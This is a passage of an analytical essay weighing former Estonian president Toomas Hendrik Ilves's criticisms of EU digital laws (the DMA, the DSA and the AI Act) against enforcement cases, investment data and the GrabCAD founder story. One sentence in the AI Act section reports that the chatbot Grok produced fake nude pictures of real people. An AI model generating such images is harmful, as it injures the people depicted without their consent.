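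Decent evidence supports the charge in the case of the DMA. Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on it, told the *Financial Times* in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the five biggest American companies, and that the EU should not add a European one just to please President Biden. Of the first six gatekeepers the Commission named, five were American and the other was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But companies qualify by size, and Europe has hardly any digital companies that big. The DMA also sets no tariff or quota. Unlike Perón's Argentina, which kept foreign goods out, it opens the market to more foreign companies, including American challengers such as Epic Games, which now runs its own app store on European iPhones.

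The charge fits the DSA less well. Its strictest rules cover services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including the German fashion retailer Zalando and the Chinese marketplaces Temu and AliExpress.

Ilves's other complaint about the DSA was that it dealt with the wrong subject. He told CEPA that when he saw the title, he thought the EU would finally create digital services that work across borders, such as prescriptions. The DSA instead uses "digital services" to mean businesses that carry or store other people's content. These businesses must let users report illegal material, give reasons when they remove something, and let users challenge the decision. Other laws define what is illegal, and the DSA doesn't make disinformation illegal. The largest platforms must also assess risks every year, including those to elections and children, keep a public archive of ads, and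 give researchers access to data.

Ilves and the Kofi Annan Commission had asked for much of that. The DSA sets no 24-hour deadline like the one he had objected to in Germany, and Germany repealed most of its own law once the DSA applied in full. He mentioned none of this in the interview. The health services he had hoped for came three years later in separate legislation.

### Side-loading

Ilves's detailed example of a bad law was the DMA's treatment of Apple. Until 2024, iPhone users could normally install apps only from Apple's App Store, where Apple checks every app and takes a commission of up to 30 percent on many sales. Ilves told CEPA in 2022 that the DMA "goes after Apple for vetting its apps", and that Europe could not allow apps that help foreigners listen to conversations or even shut down the electricity grid.

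In a second interview with CEPA, in 2025, he said that the DMA "banned side-loading", but Article 6(4) requires a gatekeeper to "allow and technically enable the installation and effective use of third-party software applications". He probably misspoke, or the editing garbled his words, because in the next sentence he argues that there is a good reason to avoid side-loading, which makes sense only as a criticism of a law that permits it.

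Article 6(4) also has a security exception. A gatekeeper may take measures to stop outside apps from endangering "the integrity of the hardware or operating system" if these are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and the gatekeeper can justify them. It may also offer settings that help users protect themselves, but may not switch them on by default. So Ilves was wrong to say in 2022 that there was "no awareness" of the problem in the legislation, though one can still argue that the exception is too narrow.

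Apple opened European iPhones to other app stores in March 2024, and later to direct downloads from some developers' websites. It still uses automated scans and human reviewers to check every app for malware and confirm that it does roughly what its developer says, but it no longer applies its rules on content and payment to apps from elsewhere. To listen in on a user, an app from any source would still have to get past this review and the iPhone's operating system, which isolates apps from each other and requires the user's permission before they can use the microphone.

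Ilves is right that side-loading adds risk. Google, whose Android phones have always permitted it, said in 2025 that it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in its own store. Apple reported in 2024 that government agencies had written to it in alarm and that some planned to block side-loading on their staff's phones. But Apple's own Mac computers have always run software from anywhere, and Pegasus, the most notorious phone spyware, got into iPhones through flaws in Apple's messaging software without the victim installing an app. The extra risk seems moderate, and it falls mainly on people who choose to side-load.

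The Commission has argued with Apple mostly about money and inconvenience. In June 2024 it opened an investigation into the fee Apple charged developers who used other app stores, and into the number of steps users had to click through. In April 2025 it preliminarily found that these terms broke the DMA. On the same day it fined Apple €500 million for breaking the DMA in another way, by stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. Apple revised its terms that June, and in September called for the EU to repeal the DMA, partly on security grounds.

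Apple's position fits poorly with Ilves's theory that security is the state's job. Here he would leave security to a company that earns a commission from the same app store it protects. A Lockean might prefer that a public authority set the security standard and several stores compete to meet it.

His general proposal is stronger than his example. In both interviews he complained that the EU checks how new legislation would affect the climate or the environment, but not security. In its internal security strategy of April 2025, the Commission promised to identify the security implications of new initiatives from the start. This is close to what he wanted, though a review inside the Commission wouldn't bind the Parliament or the member states, who rewrite most bills.

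### The fine on X and the quarrel with Washington

On 5 December 2025, Elon Musk's X received the first fine under the DSA, for €120 million. The case is a useful test of whether Ilves can both want responsible platforms and oppose the law that regulates them. Bellissens (2026) describes three breaches in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X sold the blue tick, which used to show that an account was genuine, without properly checking who had bought it. Its ad archive was too poor to show who was advertising what. It also obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

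Ilves had complained about all three problems, or had sat on a commission that did. Governments probably could not have forced X to fix them without something like the DSA. His opposition to the DMA is easier to reconcile with his views on disinformation, because the DMA is about competition. Someone can want Facebook to publish its ads and still be willing to let Apple run the only app store on the iPhone.

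Later cases have also had little to do with protecting European companies. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for not properly assessing the risk of illegal and unsafe products on its site, according to INCIBE's *European Commission fines Temu for breaches of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Newman and Brandstätter reported in *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions* (2026) that by June the Commission had issued 13 preliminary findings and planned a new step every month. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

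On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta, Facebook's owner, over scam ads that users in the EU had seen billions of times. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. This is the deepfake problem Ilves raises, applied to fraud, and here the law does place a duty on the platform. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests that Meta verify its advertisers and make it easier to report large numbers of scams. Meta can now reply, and if the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

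The Commission has done less about political disinformation. It has mainly pursued harm to children and online fraud and seems to have avoided more controversial subjects, according to the International Bar Association's *Defending democracy*. The American government calls the EU's rules "foreign censorship" and has threatened tariffs. Within weeks of the fine on X, it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

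The censorship charge doesn't fit the X case, since none of the three breaches concerned what anyone may post. But the Commission made this harder to see by keeping its first DSA decision secret. The public could read it only after Republicans on a US House committee released it in January 2026, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). That makes it difficult to accept the claim that the Commission enforces the DSA with high levels of transparency, which Peter Alexiadis, a competition lawyer at King's College London, made to the International Bar Association. X can at least challenge the decision in open court.

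Ilves does not appear to have commented on the fine or on Breton's visa. He and Washington both think Europe is targeting American companies, but he based his 2022 argument on security and growth and did not accuse the EU of censorship. European opinion has since moved further from his. The Wall Street Journal's *European Leaders See New Dangers in U.S.-Owned Social-Media Companies* (2026) reports growing calls for tighter rules, which it attributes to alleged Russian meddling and tensions with Washington.

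## Why does Ilves think Europe lags in technology, and what follows for the AI Act?

Ilves thinks Europe lags in technology mainly because its startups can't raise enough money. In his 2025 interview with CEPA he called the absence of a single capital market "the fundamental problem" and put overregulation second. That December he told Mathiesen and Treufeld (2025) that Europe would "turn into a museum" without serious reform, and that the EU's failure to unify its capital markets and share its debt was preventing it from having an effective tech sector.

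In a single capital market, a company in Tallinn could raise money in Munich or Milan as easily as at home. But insolvency law, tax procedures and financial supervisors differ in each EU country, so many investors don't invest abroad. The EU has been trying to create a single market for capital since 2015, without much success. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission in 2024 that funds in the EU raised only 5 percent of the world's venture capital (money invested in young companies in return for shares), compared with 52 percent for funds in the United States and 40 percent for those in China.

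In 2022 Ilves had given CEPA a more dramatic comparison, saying that 80 percent of financing in the United States was private equity and 20 percent came from banks, and that the EU had the reverse. This can't be right as stated. Private equity means stakes in companies that are not on a stock exchange, and American companies get far more of their money from listed shares and bonds. He may have been thinking of corporate borrowing, since American companies borrow mostly by selling bonds and European ones mostly from banks. That difference matters little to a startup, which usually can't sell bonds or get a bank loan.

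Ilves's illustration is more persuasive than his number. He imagined a long-haired young man named Steve walking into Deutsche Bank in 1975 to ask for $50,000 to build computers in a garage. The real Steve Jobs got his first big investment from Mike Markkula, who had made a fortune at Intel and put $250,000 into Apple in 1977, partly as a loan. Europe has fewer investors like Markkula because it has had fewer companies like Intel, and a capital markets law would not change that quickly.

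### Markets, grants and visas

In 2016 Ilves had emphasised the market for products more than the market for capital. In the speech in which he proposed the fifth freedom, he complained that national laws differed sector by sector and that Europe was losing its best people because it had no single market. Two other Estonians, Risto Uuk and Sten Tamkivi, gave an example of such national differences in a commentary for Fortune (2025). Uuk works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, and Tamkivi is a venture investor and was an early Skype executive. They wrote that founding a company online in Estonia takes ten minutes and costs about €200, while in Belgium it can take weeks and costs over €1,000 in notary fees alone, although both countries follow the same EU rules.

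He also dislikes EU grants. In Thought Economics' *Toomas Hendrik Ilves on Europe*, he says that a good startup often discovers after six months that its first idea was wrong, but that a company with an EU grant has to stick to its original proposal. He adds that nobody he knows in the startup world wants the money.

When CEPA asked Ilves in 2025 what he would change with a magic wand, he chose immigration. He wanted a European equivalent of the H-1B, the American visa for skilled workers, and thought America's hostility to foreigners gave Europe a huge opportunity. The EU has had a similar permit, the Blue Card, since 2009. Member states issued about 89,000 Blue Cards in 2023, slightly more than the 85,000 new H-1B visas a year that the American cap allows most companies. But Germany issued more than three quarters of them, and holders who move to another EU country have to apply again there.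 His complaint is fair if he means that Europe lacks a single visa, which is another example of fragmentation.

### The founder who left

Ilves's favourite evidence is a story about a young Estonian who, when Ilves invited him for tea or coffee, said he was moving to the United States in two weeks. Ilves told it in 2016, 2022 and 2025, and the last time he named the man's company as GrabCAD. Hardi Meybaum and a fellow engineer founded GrabCAD in Tallinn as a website where engineers share computer-aided design (CAD) files. Readers can check the story against the funding history in Stern-Peltz (2014), *SmartCap et al. exit GrabCAD for reported $100m*, and against Meybaum's own accounts in Mixergy's *TechStars Series* and Huang (2011), *From Estonia to Boston*.

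| | Ilves, 2016 | Ilves, 2022 | Ilves, 2025 | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | aged 23 | a college student | a young man at the Technical University | about 28, formerly a manager at a software firm |
| Money raised in Estonia | "some funding" | $250,000 | €200,000 | €256,000 |
| Reason for leaving | no market | no other way to get funded | no investment | customers and the CAD industry |
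| Money raised in America | $4.6 million within six months | $6 million within six months | $5–6 million within six months | $1.1 million in 2011 and $4.2 million in 2012 |
| Sale price | $100 million | over $100 million | about $100 million | reportedly $100 million |

Ilves gets the sums roughly right, although he describes as six months what took well over a year. Meybaum's reason for leaving Estonia matters more, because what the story shows depends on it. He told Mixergy that he wanted to be close to his customers. Estonia had perhaps one or two thousand mechanical engineers, he said, while Long Island alone had more than a thousand mechanical engineering firms. He entered America as a tourist, spent six weeks each in Boston and Silicon Valley, and chose Boston, which had three big CAD companies.

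This is closest to the 2016 version. A true single market would have made it easier to sell from Tallinn to German engineers, but would not have moved the CAD industry out of Boston. In the 2025 version, the founder says he can't get any investment in Estonia, just after Ilves says the founder got €200,000 there. Part of that money came from the state-owned Estonian Development Fund.

Still, money was probably part of the reason GrabCAD stayed in America and grew there. It eventually raised about $14 million, mostly from investors around Boston, according to Xconomy's *The Story Behind GrabCAD’s Acquisition*. Meybaum said Estonian investors valued startups lower and so took a bigger share for the same money. They also asked him for a business plan, which came to about fifty pages, and he stopped looking for new customers while he wrote it. Within two years he had dropped the service the company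 started with. GrabCAD is therefore a fairly good example of Ilves's complaint about investors who want a fixed plan, although he doesn't use it for that.

Ilves told CEPA in 2022 that GrabCAD's success "would have never happened in Europe". Nobody can know that, but Bolt, a ride-hailing company, raised €628 million in January 2022 and kept its headquarters in Tallinn. The main investors in that round were American, which supports Ilves's view that the money is in America but contradicts his view that companies have to move there. Estonia also didn't lose everything when GrabCAD left. According to *After the exit* (Roonemaa, 2015), the developers stayed in Tallinn, and Meybaum said after the sale that the company was hiring there faster than before.

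The story can't show anything about overregulation. The founder doesn't complain about a regulation in any of the three versions, and he left in 2010, before the GDPR, the DMA or the AI Act existed. The legal obstacles he mentioned to Mixergy were his lack of an American business visa and a company structure that American investors disliked. It is also a single case, which Ilves remembers because the company did well. An older study from Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm with many startup clients, is better evidence for his ranking of the causes. It found that growing European companies expanded to the United States mainly for access to capital, and secondly because they lacked a uniform market at home. It also found that European investors concentrated on early funding, which fits what happened to GrabCAD.

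### What he said about the AI Act

Ilves has said little in public about the AI Act. When CEPA asked him about it in 2025, he gave a four-sentence answer. He said first that the Act "certainly hasn't helped the EU to become an AI power". Telling people what they can't do is the wrong starting point, he continued, because "you don't really know what you can or cannot do beforehand". He ended by saying that not everyone who legislates in the European Parliament is good at understanding technology. (His son Luukas Ilves also writes about EU policy on AI, and the two are easy to confuse.)

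Ilves gave e-Estonia a different explanation, saying that neither Estonia nor Europe would ever match China and the United States in AI "simply because not enough money has been invested in it". He didn't mention regulation. The two remarks are compatible, since he told CEPA only that the Act hadn't helped, not that it had done harm. But if underinvestment is the only reason, repealing the Act would not make Europe an AI power.

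The evidence fits the remark about money better. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, and no EU country received more than Britain. None of the Act's obligations applied until February 2025, and Britain isn't in the EU. The Act could have put investors off before then, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, and American investors did pull back from Europe after the GDPR. But this could explain only a small part of such a large gap.

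Investors also put €1.7 billion into the French AI developer Mistral in September 2025, a month after the rules on general-purpose models took effect. Most of the money came from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The sum was unusually large for Europe, though OpenAI had raised $40 billion in a single round that spring.

### The Act and its timetable

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, set out in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. Most systems, such as spam filters and video games, carry minimal risk, and the Act does not regulate them. Chatbots and systems that generate images or text carry limited risk, and their makers mainly have to tell people that AI is involved. Systems that sort job applicants or decide on loans are high-risk. Uses at the top level are banned, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, and some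 predictive policing. A company that ignores a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

General-purpose models, which can write both code and poems, don't fit these levels. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft.

Companies should have had to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. But the European standards bodies, which were to write the technical standards that show companies how to comply, missed their deadline of August 2025. The European Commission therefore proposed more time. Parliament approved the simplifying law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the member states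 followed on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these main dates:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans
- 2 August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: transparency rules, and the start of enforcement
- 2 December 2026: a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material
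- 2 December 2027: requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring
- 2 August 2028: requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys

The law also exempts machinery makers from applying the Act directly, and it lets the Commission limit the Act where another product law has similar requirements, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The law keeps the main requirements for high-risk AI. A critic in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only gained time. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, also wants simpler rules, and in ICDS's *Kristen Michal* (2026) he argues against "a rulebook that tries to cover every question and exception".

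### Can legislators know beforehand?

Ilves's objection to prohibitions is weak against most of the Act's bans. *The Regulation of AI* (Pölle, 2026) points out that the Act mainly limits particular uses and does not try to control the development of the technology. Legislators don't need to predict the next model to decide that a government shouldn't give its citizens a social score. Ilves described China to CEPA in 2022 as "algorithmic authoritarian", and the ban on social scoring is aimed at that kind of government. His call for security reviews of new laws also assumes that legislators have some foresight.

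He has a better case on general-purpose models. The Commission proposed the Act nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators added the rules on such models during the negotiations. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* makes much the same criticism, that models with so many uses fit poorly into fixed risk categories. The new ban on sexual deepfakes is another example. Legislators left it out in 2024 and added it only after a scandal in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced fake nude pictures of real people. Lawmaking would go roughly this way if legislators waited to see what a technology does. Waiting allowed them to write a precise rule, but it came too late to protect the people in the pictures.

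In 2016, years before the AI Act, Ilves told Monocle's *Q&A* that people who "don't get technology" were in charge of policy, that the ignorance was especially great in Europe, and that some of them were trying to block new business models such as the sharing economy. He doesn't say which parts of the Act result from ignorance, and haste may explain more. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law" in GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, although he added that the law's design allows it to evolve. The Act also set a deadline that depended on standards nobody had written yet, which looks like a result of the same haste.

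### Tax advice and disability benefits

Ilves is much more enthusiastic about AI in government than about making Europe an AI power. He told e-Estonia that Estonians had always done ingenious things with technology from elsewhere and should do the same with AI. He described to Delano a system in which businesses make their transactions online through the tax agency. They would no longer have to file quarterly reports or employ a traditional accountant, and AI would give them real-time financial advice and suggest tax breaks.

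Suppose such a system notices that a café qualifies for a tax break and tells the owner. This use isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes law enforcement and public benefits for individuals, but not tax advice for companies, and the Act's preamble says that the administrative work of tax authorities does not count as law enforcement. The Act requires very little here, except that if the advice comes from a chatbot, the owner must be able to tell that it is a machine.

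Suppose the café's former cook applies for a disability benefit, and a welfare agency uses AI to judge whether she qualifies. That system is high-risk because the list covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements apply from December 2027 in fields that include access to essential services.

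The developer will have to identify the risks, check the training data for bias, test the system's accuracy, document how it works and make it keep logs. Before using the system, the agency will have to assess its effect on people's rights, register the use in an EU database and assign trained officials who can overrule it. The agency must also tell the cook that it is using AI, and if the system's output leads to a refusal, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties. Agencies with older systems have longer to comply, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

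That is a lot of work for a small country's welfare agency, but governments already know what can happen without it. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in its checks on childcare benefits and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. This harm was known before the Act, which responds with requirements rather than a ban.

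Much of Estonia's automation falls outside the Act. A program that only follows rules written by people, such as one that pays a fixed child benefit after each birth, doesn't count as AI under it. So the Act hardly affects the tax adviser Ilves hopes for, and it allows automatic benefits as long as the decision is simple enough for fixed rules.

### Kaljulaid's case for firm rules

Kersti Kaljulaid, who succeeded Ilves as president in 2016, reached the opposite conclusion about AI companies. In November 2023, talks on the Act had stalled because France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of general-purpose models to make only voluntary commitments. Kaljulaid (2023), in *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People*, urged negotiators to insist on binding rules. She argued that social media companies had known for years that their products harmed girls and had failed to act,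 so promises from AI companies would not be enough. Less than two weeks later, negotiators agreed on an Act with binding rules for these models.

A handful of rich companies build the most powerful models, and thousands of small European firms build products on top of them. Her economic argument was that if the law doesn't require the developers to make their models safe, the cost and the liability fall on the small firms, which can't change the models. She noted that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, supported regulation. Uuk and Tamkivi made a similar point two years later. By their count, about ten companies in the world build models that fall under the Act's safety and security requirements, and these companies can afford to comply.

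This answers part of Ilves's objection, since rules for ten very large developers are unlikely to stop a student in Tallinn from starting a company. It is less convincing for the high-risk requirements, which can apply to a small firm that sells hiring software.

Kaljulaid also pointed out that Estonia has a thriving startup scene under the same EU rules as Germany. That shows that EU law doesn't prevent startups and that national differences matter a great deal. But because both countries are subject to EU law, you would have to compare them with somewhere outside the EU to find out how much it holds startups back.

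The AI Act meets Ilves's standard on security better than the DMA did, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to guard against attackers. In August 2026, after hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the Act as a safeguard against hostile actors (Borak, 2026, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*).
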